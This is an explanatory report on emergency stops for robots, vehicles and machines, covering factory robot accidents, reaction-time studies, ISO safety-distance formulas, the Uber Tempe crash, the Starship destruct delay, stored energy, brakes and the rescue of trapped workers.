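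A sensor fault had stopped a machine inside one of the plant's robot cells. Several employees, including two supervisors, went in through the front gate to find the fault. None of them put a personal lock on the gate to hold it open and keep the robots off. About a minute later, the operator followed them in. A robot started up and crushed her against another machine while she stood a foot and a half from her supervisor.

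Each cell had a control panel next to its front gate, with a button that put the robots on hold. The judge worked out the time of the accident from the reactions of employees standing at the panel. But the judge's decision says only that co-workers "eventually freed" her, without describing what they tried. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*, which reports the company's guilty plea and sentence, does not describe the rescue either.

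Portside's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom*, a reprint of a 2017 Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that a co-worker hit the line's emergency shut-off, but the robot still held the woman and nobody knew how to make it release her. The team leader drove a forklift to the break room and brought back a maintenance technician, who worked in a different part of the plant and had no idea what to do. The woman was still trapped when emergency crews arrived several minutes later.

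This account conflicts with the official record. Ajin stated in its plea agreement that co-workers had freed her. The article also says she went in to clear the fault herself, and it does not mention the supervisors who were already inside. But one of the article's sources was a colleague who worked beside her, and the judge later believed this colleague's testimony about workers entering the cells without locking them out. The article is therefore reasonable evidence that the rescuers were confused, but weaker evidence of who released her.

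If a co-worker did press the shut-off at Ajin, all four conditions were met: someone was close enough, recognised the right stop and used it without hesitation. The rescuers still needed to know how to move the robot safely.

### Where to put the button

Standards give designers little guidance on where to put an e-stop. In a paper in the DGUV proceedings, Hiroyasu Ikeda and colleagues collected the few figures they could find. IEC 60204-1 puts the button at least 0.6 m above the floor. One semiconductor industry guideline gives a height of 838 to 1,638 mm, and another gives a maximum distance of 3 m from the working position.

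Ikeda's team tested which positions of an e-stop button let people press it fastest. They mounted the button on a stand with adjustable height and angle, and put a lamp 1.5 m in front of the person to represent a robot moving unexpectedly. When the lamp came on, the person pressed the button. Two cameras tracked markers on the back of the hand and the elbow, and a computer measured the time from the lamp lighting to the button's contacts opening.

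One right-handed person first pressed the button at nine positions on a vertical plane. Presses took longer the further the button was from the centre, where the hand started. They were also slow at low positions, which Ikeda's team linked to how far the person had to look away from the lamp. A worker in a real cell would also have to look away from the robot to find a low button.

In a second test with five men, the researchers scaled the button's height to each man's shoulder height and its distance to his arm length. In one example with the button at shoulder height, pressing it took 0.71 seconds from full arm's length and 0.44 seconds from half a metre closer. Tilting the button 45 degrees to the floor gave the shortest time in over 80% of trials in which everything else stayed the same, but the advantage was no longer clear when other factors varied too. The men did not get faster with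 practice, probably because they became tired or lost concentration.

Etherton and Collins recommend limiting a robot to 25 cm per second when people have to work near it with the power on. At that speed, a robot moves 11 cm in 0.44 seconds and 18 cm in 0.71 seconds, before it begins to stop. The 7 cm difference could matter if a worker's hand is between a gripper and a fixture, but the time spent walking to the button matters far more. A worker walking at 1.5 m per second needs two seconds to cover the 3 m that the semiconductor guideline allows, and the robot moves another 50 cm in that time.

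These times are probably close to the best people can manage. The men were expecting the lamp and knew where the button was and what to do, whereas a worker in an emergency may have to recognise the danger, find the button and work out what to do. Ikeda's team also measured only speed. They acknowledged that a person in a hurry may miss the button or fail to press it all the way in, and left the reliability of each position for later work. The fastest position may not be the most reliable, so a speed test with five men is not enough to settle where a button should go.

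### Buttons for the wrong machine, or for none

In a factory with many similar machines, people can easily misjudge which ones a control has stopped. Fortune (2023) describes an accident at Tesla's factory near Austin, Texas, in 2021. An engineer was working on three robots and did not realise that only two were off. The third pinned him against a surface and pushed its claws into his back and arm. Another worker hit an emergency stop button, and the engineer got out. The account comes from two unnamed witnesses who spoke to the news site The Information, so it is weaker evidence than an official investigation.

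ISO 13850 permits small stop zones, which keep more of the factory running but make it more likely that someone presses a button that does not stop the machine in front of them. One button that stops everything nearby is probably easier to use for a bystander who has never worked on the line.

Chinniah's accident reports from Quebec include similar confusion among people operating controls. In 23 of the 106 accidents, a co-worker's action contributed to the injury. Fourteen of these co-workers started a machine without knowing that somebody was in the danger zone, and one started a machine by using the wrong switch. Another reset an e-stop that someone had pressed, not knowing that this would restart the machine. ISO 13850 does not allow a reset to restart a machine.

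An e-stop button may also not be connected to any machine. A modern teach pendant has its own e-stop button, and on some robots workers can unplug the pendant or use it by radio. Because the e-stop circuit is fail-safe, unplugging the pendant would normally stop the robot, just as a broken wire would. To let the robot work without the pendant, manufacturers supply a bridging plug or a switch that closes the circuit again. The robot then runs normally, but the button on the unplugged pendant does nothing, even though the pendant may still be within reach. The button on a wireless pendant can also stop working if the battery is flat or if someone has disconnected the pendant from the robot.

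A stop button that doesn't work is worse than no button, because someone may press it instead of a working one and lose several seconds waiting for the robot to stop before looking for another.

ISO 13850 addresses this by requiring the machine to have at least one e-stop that is permanently available, for example in a fixed position, so that people never depend on the pendant alone. The designer must also take at least one measure to keep people from confusing active and inactive buttons. These measures include a button that lights up only when it is active, a cover that hides the button when it is inactive, and a proper place for the employer to store disconnected pendants.

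Lighting the button is probably the best of these measures, since people can see whether it works when they need it. Storing the pendant is the weakest, because somebody has to put it away every time.

### The escalator at Davis station

Even a working, clearly marked button within arm's reach may go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) draws on local news reports to describe a death at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt began to choke him. Station camera footage shows riders passing for over twenty minutes without pressing the stop button beside the escalator. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

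Two of the riders pulled at him briefly before moving on, so they were willing to do something, but it may not have occurred to them that they could stop the escalator. Others may not have realised that he was in danger, or may have thought he was drunk or asleep. The video doesn't show which of these explanations is right, or whether some riders were unwilling to help.

Perez also cites a study of surveillance footage, which found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. This suggests such inaction is unusual, although a fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than a man lying at the foot of an escalator.

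People may also have good reason to hesitate. Perez points out that a sudden stop can injure other riders, and a passer-by may worry about causing an accident or getting into trouble. On factory machines, ISO 13850 makes the designer responsible for considering the effects of a stop, but this reassures the person at the button only if they know about it.

### Driverless cars

Most people who see a driverless car doing something dangerous are outside it, and there is no red button on its bodywork for them to press. What they can do depends on who they are:

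- Passengers in the robotaxis of Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US service, can use a "pull over" button on a screen or in the app, and can call support staff. The button requests an ordinary stop, and the car's software chooses where to make it. If that software is at fault, the request may not help.
- Remote staff at Waymo can talk to passengers and answer questions that the car's software sends them, for example about how to get around an obstacle. They advise the software rather than steering the car themselves.
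- Police officers can call the company's hotline for first responders. If they can get into the car, they can also disable autonomous driving and turn the vehicle off, which Waymo teaches in an online course of about half an hour, according to the article *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*.
- Firefighters can also disconnect the battery and cut into the car. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), which covers the company's Jaguar I-PACE cars, has pages on disconnecting the 12-volt and high-voltage batteries, preventing the car from rolling away and avoiding the places where it is dangerous to cut.

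To disable a car, a firefighter has to know the procedure for that particular model. According to Waymo's web page *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol*, the company has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies. That figure counts everyone who attended, so it doesn't show how many could still disable a car months later.

California now regulates part of this access. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can electronically order driverless cars out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

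Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies must provide a two-way communication link and access to a manual override, and update their plans for first responders every year. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that these plans must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road. This matters because a vehicle stopped in the wrong place may itself create an emergency.

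When ordered to clear an area, a company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, though the last car may take longer to get out. Police can also issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a car breaks the rules, but the notice doesn't change what the car is doing at the time.

The rules give first responders much better access to a stationary car than to a moving one. An officer can't reach the manual override of a car that is driving away, so the officer has to phone the company. The company has 30 seconds to answer, and a car going 30 mph travels about 400 m in that time. The officer must then explain which car is causing the problem, and a remote worker has to get it to stop.

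## How long does it take to stop a machine once something has gone wrong?

A machine keeps moving while someone notices the danger and reaches for the button, and it moves a little further after they press it. *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987) divides a robot's stopping time into five parts: the person's perception, decision and movement, then the controller's response, and finally the braking, which is the only part when the robot slows down.

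Suppose that a robot arm is moving at 2 m/s and that the first four parts take 0.7 seconds in total. The arm travels 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 m before it begins to brake. If it then slows evenly to a standstill over 0.4 seconds, its average speed while braking is 1 m/s, and it travels another 0.4 m. In general, the stopping distance is

v × t + v² ÷ 2a,

where v is the speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration, which is 5 m/s² in this example. Robot standards limit the arm to 250 mm/s when a person controls it manually at close range. With the same delay and the same deceleration, it stops in about 0.18 m.

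| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.4 m | 0.4 m | 1.8 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.175 m | 0.006 m | 0.18 m |

At the lower speed, better brakes would make almost no difference, because the arm covers 97% of the distance before it starts to brake. The 0.7 seconds is also a low estimate, since the men in Ikeda's experiment needed about that long just to press a button at arm's length when they were expecting the signal.

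### Experiments with unexpected robot movements

In the 1980s, a few researchers measured how quickly people react when a robot does something wrong, mainly to find out how slowly it should move near a programmer. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, called the limit of 25 cm per second "clearly arbitrary". They knew of only one speed recommendation that seemed to be based on an experiment, a Japanese limit of 14 cm per second.

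In that experiment, which Sugimoto and colleagues published in 1984, people pressed a button on a teach pendant to make a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop button. Some took much longer, and the average plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds. A robot moving at 14 cm per second travels 20 cm in that time. A programmer's face may be 20 to 30 cm from the robot, so the arm would barely stop before reaching it. At 25 cm per second, the arm would travel 36 cm and hit the programmer.

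Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment of their own with nine men aged 20 to 60. Each man watched a robot arm move back and forth between two points 20 to 30 times, and had to hit an emergency button if it went past its target. The arm did this three times per trial, at random. The researchers tested four speeds:

- At 15 cm per second, the arm overran by 6 cm on average, which corresponds to a reaction time of about 0.40 seconds.
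- At 25 cm per second, the reaction time fell to 0.31 seconds, so the arm went only about 1.5 cm further.
- At 45 cm per second, the reaction time was about 0.25 seconds and the overrun 10.9 cm.

Tripling the speed therefore did not quite double the distance. Helander and colleagues attributed this to faster overruns being easier to see. A very slow robot may be less safe than its speed suggests, although the slowest speed in this experiment still produced the shortest distance.

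These reaction times are probably much shorter than those in a factory. The men had practised, had nothing else to do and knew that the arm would sometimes overrun. About one movement in eight was a fault, whereas a factory worker might watch thousands of normal movements before seeing a dangerous one.

Helander and colleagues proposed a model that takes this into account. In it, a person who is unsure whether a robot's movement is dangerous weighs the consequences of stopping a healthy robot against those of missing a dangerous movement. In the standard theory behind the model, the strength of evidence the person should require before pressing the button rises in proportion to the odds against danger. If one movement in eight is dangerous, those odds are seven to one. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, they are 9,999 to one, so the person should require evidence about 1,400 times as strong,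 assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad. According to Helander and colleagues, people adjust their threshold less than this. But pressure to keep the production line moving can raise it further.

A person with a high threshold for pressing the stop button may press it late or not at all, and average reaction times leave out the people who never press it. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) also suggests that the main problem may be detecting the robot's movement, because a technician's work demands so much attention.

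*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested some of these demands on five students and four industrial workers. The robot travelled further before they stopped it if they were also doing a more complex task or if the movement began at the edge of their field of view. It also travelled further in dim light of 10 lux, but increasing the light beyond 100 lux made no difference. Beauchamp recommended that robots without dead-man switches move no faster than 17 cm per second near people.

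Button design matters less. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) tested ten button positions and two button sizes on twelve men. The men held down a touch pad while watching a robot, and when it moved erratically, they let go and pressed the e-stop. Their hands took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds on average to get from the pad to the button. Buttons on the front of the pendant were fastest to reach, and one-inch buttons were about 7% faster than half-inch ones.

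Collins started the clock when the hand left the pad, so these times exclude the time taken to notice and decide. The best and worst buttons differed by about 0.06 seconds, or 1.5 cm of movement at 25 cm per second. Sugimoto's participants took 0.53 seconds from the start of the robot's movement. The two experiments used different set-ups, but the gap between their times suggests that people spend most of the time recognising that something is wrong.

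The evidence on reaction times is limited. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 studies of human performance with robots. The experiments described here had nine to twelve participants each, except Sugimoto's, for which Helander and colleagues give no number. They are enough to show that reaction time varies with the task and the surroundings, but not to establish a maximum reaction time.

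### How long the robot itself takes

Robot makers can measure the rest of the delay, and the controller's share of it is often tiny. *Safe Stopping Distance*, a section of a Mitsubishi robot manual, gives a delay of about 7.1 milliseconds between an internal stop command and the start of deceleration. An arm moving at 2 m/s travels about 14 mm in that time. A stop signal from outside may take longer because the input filter adds its own delay.

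Braking takes longer and depends on what the robot is doing. Epson's *Appendix B* graphs stopping time and distance after an emergency stop for one of its robots. Epson tested the robot at 100%, 66% and 33% of its speed, maximum payload and reach. *Appendix C* covers the same conditions for a stop that begins when someone opens a guard.

Speed, payload and reach can each considerably change how far a robot travels before it stops and how long that takes. If the deceleration stays the same, the braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a robot at 66% speed needs about 44% of the full distance and one at 33% needs about 11%. Payload and reach affect the deceleration. A load at full reach resists a change in rotation about nine times as much as the same load at a third of that reach, so the same brake takes longer to stop it. On a vertical axis, the load can also drop before the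 brake closes.

A stopping time in a brochure is therefore of little use without the speed, load and reach at which it was measured. Epson's tests also moved one joint at a time, whereas working robots often move several at once. An employer who changes the gripper or speeds up the programme may need to measure the stopping time again.

### From stopping time to safety distance

ISO has a standard, ISO 13855, for working out how far a light curtain or similar safeguard must be from the danger. Its 2010 edition used the formula

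S = K × T + C.

S is the minimum distance and K is the speed at which a person approaches, which is 1,600 mm per second for walking. T is the time from the moment the safeguard detects the person until the machine is safe. C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get past the safeguard before it reacts. If the machine takes 0.5 seconds to stop, the first part of the formula gives

1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm,

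so the light curtain has to be at least 80 cm from the danger, plus the allowance.

ISO replaced this edition in November 2024. The new formula, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, is

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z.

D<sub>DS</sub> is the allowance for reaching past the safeguard, and Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement error or brakes that weaken. For arms and hands, K starts at 2,000 mm per second, which gives 1,000 mm in this example. Because that is over 500 mm, designers may use 1,600 mm per second instead, provided the final distance is at least 500 mm. This gives 800 mm before the allowances, the same as in the old edition, but the allowances may differ.

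Designers can calculate the total stopping time, T, by adding the response time of the safety circuit, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. If they measure it instead, they have to use the longest of ten measurements, since an average would leave people unprotected about half the time.

The new edition also covers machines that move towards the person while stopping. The arm from the first example moves at 2 m/s and brakes over 0.4 seconds. If the safety circuit adds 0.1 seconds, the arm travels 0.2 m before braking and 0.4 m while braking. The person may walk 0.8 m in the same half-second, so the safeguard has to detect them at least 1.4 m away, plus the allowances.

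The formula works for automatic safeguards because timing starts when the sensor detects someone. After that, only hardware affects T, and engineers can measure its slowest response. The formula applies only to people walking or reaching at a normal pace, since ISO excludes running, jumping and falling.

An e-stop has no comparable starting point. ISO's list of safeguards for this standard includes light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats, interlocked gates and two-hand controls, but not e-stops. Nobody can give a maximum time for noticing the danger and pressing the button. Adding Sugimoto's average of 0.53 seconds to T would lengthen the calculated distance by about 0.85 m, and adding 1.42 seconds by 2.3 m. The delay of at least ten minutes at the die-casting plant in Michigan would make the distance almost a kilometre.

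### The Uber crash in Tempe

Replacing the person with sensors and software does not necessarily make the delay short. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

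| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
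| 1.2 | 43 mph | Predicted a collision and began a one-second suppression of braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengaged when the operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors had detected the woman in time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. So 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds passed before the software predicted a collision.

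Uber had added the one-second suppression because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard or find another path, and the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert when the suppression began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, less than the fastest average reaction time Helander and colleagues measured.

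After the suppression, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, it would sound the alert and slow the car gradually, even though braking hard might have made the impact less severe.

In addition to the suppression, Uber had limited emergency braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking within these limits from the moment the software predicted the collision would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If the car could have braked at 7 m/s² immediately, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph.

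The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had arranged for them to switch off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car would have missed her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

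Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation may be too favourable. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

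Uber's design made this failure much more dangerous. Uber had disabled one automatic braking system and restricted the other, assuming a person would step in. About five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with several changes:

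- The software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even if it could only soften the impact.
- Braking could build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command would take priority.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
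- Each car again carried two operators, and a camera monitored the driver's attention.

In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was now testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before, so this doesn't show that its original concern was unfounded. Before the crash, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these involved sudden braking.

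### The Starship destruct command

In Tempe, most of the delay came before any command to brake, but on the first flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket, on 20 April 2023, an unexpected delay came after the command to destroy the vehicle. Large rockets carry explosives that break them up if they leave their planned course, to keep them from flying towards populated areas. Starship's system was autonomous, so an onboard computer could trigger the explosives without waiting for a person.

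When SpaceX's Starship deviated from its expected trajectory, the safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay". The quotation is from a letter to SpaceX dated 7 September 2023 from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches and oversaw the company's investigation. MyRGV, a Texas news site, quotes the letter.

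The passage does not give the length of the delay. Fortune (2023) cites SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, as putting it at nearly a minute, while other accounts of his remarks put it at about 40 seconds. Either would be a long time for a rocket, which travels 4 km in 40 seconds for every 100 m/s of speed.

ISO 13855 counts stopping time until the risk has been reduced as intended, not until the system issues a command. By that measure, Starship's destruct system took most of a minute after firing to stop the rocket. A test that checked only whether the computer sent the command, or whether the explosives went off, could have missed this delay. Engineers also need to know how quickly the explosives destroy the vehicle under flight conditions, which is hard to test without losing a rocket.

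SpaceNews reported that SpaceX said it had since made the destruct system more reliable. When the FAA (2023) closed the investigation, it listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of safety-critical systems such as this one. SpaceX had to complete every action that affected public safety and get a change to its licence before it could launch again.

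## What can still move or crush after the power is cut?

Cutting the power stops energy from entering a machine but doesn't remove the energy already stored in it. A raised arm can fall, a compressed spring can expand and a charged capacitor can give someone a shock. A machine at rest may hold more energy than a moving one. A 100 kg load moving at 2 m/s carries 200 joules, while the same load hanging one metre above the floor stores about 980.

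| Stored energy | What can happen after the power is cut | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Height | A raised arm or load falls | Spring-applied brake, or a prop or locking pin during repairs |
| Momentum | A blade or drum keeps turning | Brake under power before cutting it; keep the guard locked until the machine is at rest |
| Springs | An arm jumps when someone removes the part that holds it | Lock the spring or relieve its tension first |
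| Compressed air | A cylinder keeps pushing | Vent the air, after supporting anything it holds up |
| Hydraulic pressure | Fluid under pressure moves an arm with the pump off | Drain the pressure vessels, after supporting the load |
| Electrical charge | Capacitors in the drive give a shock | Isolate the drive, wait for it to discharge and measure the voltage |

Removing one kind of energy can release another. Venting a cylinder removes its force, but if the cylinder was holding up a tool, the tool drops. A vacuum gripper may drop its workpiece when the pump stops. An emergency stop therefore usually leaves some energy in place and relies on brakes or valves to contain it. For maintenance, US lockout rules go further and require workers to relieve, disconnect or restrain any remaining energy after locking the isolating switch.

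### Why Safe Torque Off can drop a load

On a vertical axis, the motor often holds the load up. STO removes that support at once, but Schneider Electric warns that the holding brake takes time to close. Until the brake closes, only friction and the mechanism's inertia slow the fall.

If the load starts from rest, it can fall no further in this gap than it would in free fall, which is

d = ½ × g × t²,

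where g is 9.81 m/s² and t is the delay. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, this gives ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² = 0.049 m, or 49 mm. Doubling the delay quadruples the distance. The load is also moving by the time the brake closes, so it needs a further distance to stop. The table assumes that the brake then slows it at 5 m/s².

| Delay before the brake closes | Fall during the delay | Speed when the brake closes | Further fall while braking | Total |
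|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 49 mm | 1.0 m/s | 96 mm | 145 mm |
| 0.2 s | 196 mm | 2.0 m/s | 385 mm | 581 mm |

Real axes usually fall less, because the load also has to turn the gears and the motor. But a load that was already moving down at 0.5 m/s when STO acted could fall 50 mm further in the first 0.1 seconds. Even the smallest drop in the table is enough to crush a hand.

The simplest remedy is to close the brake before removing the torque. In a category 1 stop, the drive can bring the load to rest and hold it until the brake has closed, so the load hardly moves when STO then removes the torque. But if the drive fails, the load falls until the brake catches it.

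### Brakes that somebody has to test

Spring-applied holding brakes are fail-safe, but the part that switches their current may not be. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Restrictions*, a section of a drive manual, warns that the drive's built-in brake control is not safety-related, so a fault there might keep current flowing and hold the brake open. Schneider Electric tells users not to rely on the drive's internal holding brake for safety. If people's safety depends on a load staying up, users must fit a certified external brake, but the drive has no safety-related output to control it.

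Some drives offer a function called Safe Brake Control, which ensures that the brake receives the command to close. It can't detect whether the closed brake grips. STOBER, a German drive manufacturer, points out that wear or oil on the brake can let an axis drop. Its drives therefore also have a Safe Brake Test, which checks the brake's torque to reveal any loss before the brake becomes too weak to hold the load. Depending on the risk assessment, the test may run once per production cycle or every eight hours at the start of a shift. If the brake fails the test, the drive can bed it in and test it again.

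STOBER also summarises recommendations on gravity-loaded axes from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) and the stricter 2019 machine-tool standard that builds on them, ISO 16090-1. The DGUV recommends regular brake tests, and the standard always requires them. Both suggest measures such as a second brake if someone could be wholly or partly underneath the axis.

People often work underneath a robot's vertical axis. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015) describes gantry robots, which load machine tools from above so that workers have free access to the machine for maintenance and setup. This layout puts the robot's vertical axis above those workers.

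A second brake helps most if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. STOBER combines a spring-loaded brake with a permanent-magnet brake, so a weakness in one design need not affect the other. But one brake is in the motor and the other is between the motor and the gearbox, so if the gearbox broke, the load could fall even with both brakes closed. Oil might also reach both brakes. STOBER has a commercial interest in recommending two brakes because it sells this combination, but the guidance it cites comes from an insurer that pays for the injuries.

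Counterweights reduce the force that a brake has to hold. Suppose an 80 kg counterweight balances most of a 100 kg load. With the brake open and the motor off, the 20 kg difference has to accelerate 180 kg, so the load accelerates downward at about a ninth of the free-fall rate. In 0.2 seconds it drops 22 mm, compared with 196 mm without the counterweight. But the counterweight also stores energy. If the gripper releases a 40 kg workpiece, the counterweight is heavier than the remaining 60 kg, and the axis tends to rise. Springs and gas cylinders, which many large robot arms use to balance weight, keep pulling or pushing after somebody has switched off the power and locked the switch.

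### The lawsuit over a robot at Tesla's Fremont plant

In a lawsuit against Tesla and the robot manufacturer FANUC, a robotics technician alleges that a robot's arm struck him with the force of a counterbalance weight of about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes), threw him to the floor and knocked him unconscious. On 22 July 2023, he was helping an engineer take apart a FANUC robot at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California. According to the complaint, as Manufacturing Dive quotes it, the engineer was trying to remove the motor at the robot's base to reach the cables and hoses inside when the arm "suddenly and without warning released with great force".

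*Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* (Rohrlich, 2025) reports that workers had moved the robot from its usual place on the Model 3 production line to a location that, according to the complaint, was not designated for such equipment. The complaint also alleges that the defendants failed to make sure the robot was "safely de-energized, secured, and stable" before the work began, according to a weaker source, Evotek's *Tesla Technician Sues for $51 Million Over Robot Malfunction Injury*.

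These are the technician's claims. The complaint also alleges that Tesla has video of the accident but has not let the technician see it, and that the company afterwards introduced new rigging and safety procedures for the robot. The technician sued in a California state court in July 2025, and the case had moved to federal court by 19 September. Tesla then asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that California law limits an injured employee to workers' compensation. In that argument, Tesla doesn't address what moved the arm. No ruling appears to have been reported.

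If the account is right, an e-stop would probably have made no difference. On many robots, the holding brake is inside the motor, so a worker who unbolts the motor also removes the brake, and pressing the e-stop can't restore it. The arm has to rest on a support, or someone has to lock the counterbalance, before anyone loosens the motor's bolts.

### Freeing a trapped person

The brakes that keep a robot arm from falling when the power is cut can also hold it against a person it has pinned. The motor stops pushing, but the brakes lock the joints where they are, so the person is still squeezed. On a hydraulic arm, fluid trapped behind a closed valve can have the same effect. This may be why the co-worker's stop at Ajin USA did not free the operator, and why the worker in Michigan in 1984 needed someone to move the robot off him.

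Rescuers have roughly three ways to do this, and each has its own difficulty:

- They can drive the arm away with the teach pendant. This requires power, so somebody has to reset the e-stop while the person is still in the machine, and then choose the right joint and direction. A wrong choice increases the pressure.
- They can release the brakes. Many robots have a button for each joint, or a device for turning the motor by hand. But once a brake opens, gravity may push the arm further into the person, so rescuers may have to support it with a hoist first.
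- They can lift or dismantle part of the machine, which takes tools and time, and may release a spring.

The 2011 edition of the robot standard ISO 10218-1 required manufacturers to design robots so that people could move the axes without drive power in an emergency, and one person could do it alone where practicable. The controls had to be easy to reach but protected against accidental use. The manual had to explain the procedure, warn that gravity and released brakes can create new dangers, and recommend training for emergencies.

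This gives rescuers a way to move the arm, but a manual in an office is little help to the person standing next to the robot. DGUV notes that nobody can judge a robot installation's hazards just by watching it, because the movements are complex and a waiting robot may start unexpectedly. Likewise, a rescuer can't see which joint of a locked arm carries the weight or which way the arm will move when the brake opens. Employers could deal with much of this by having each shift practise on the actual robot, with a dummy in place of a person.

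### Robots that need power to stand

A fixed arm with good brakes stays in place when the power goes off. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. If a 1.7 m robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s. Robots usually fold at the knees and hips instead, which shortens the reach of the fall, but the robot could still land on anyone close enough to press a button on it.

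Manufacturers can have the robot lower itself before the power goes off. The software kit for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, has one stop command that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle first. Agility Robotics has added a category 1 stop to its two-legged robot, Digit.

A controlled descent safely releases the energy stored in the robot's height, but it needs working motors, sensors and balance software. If one of these caused the dangerous movement, the descent may fail as well. An immediate power cut doesn't depend on them, but it lets the robot fall. It is probably sensible to attempt the descent under a strict time limit and then remove the motor torque, whatever position the robot is in. People would still have to keep out of the area where it could land.

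No published ISO standard yet settles such questions for industrial robots that balance. According to the proposal for one, which the British trade association MTA published, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these machines, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not apply to factories.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, wheels or by other means. Factories already use such robots. The standard includes those that work on ground of varying height, where crouching safely may be harder than on a flat floor. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists it on its page *ISO/WD 25785-1* as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which must still go through further drafts and votes before publication. The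 German institute DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

### The claims about emergency stops at Figure AI

Figure AI, a California company, builds humanoid robots. Its former head of product safety sued it in federal court on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025), alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. Several of his claims concern the emergency stop.

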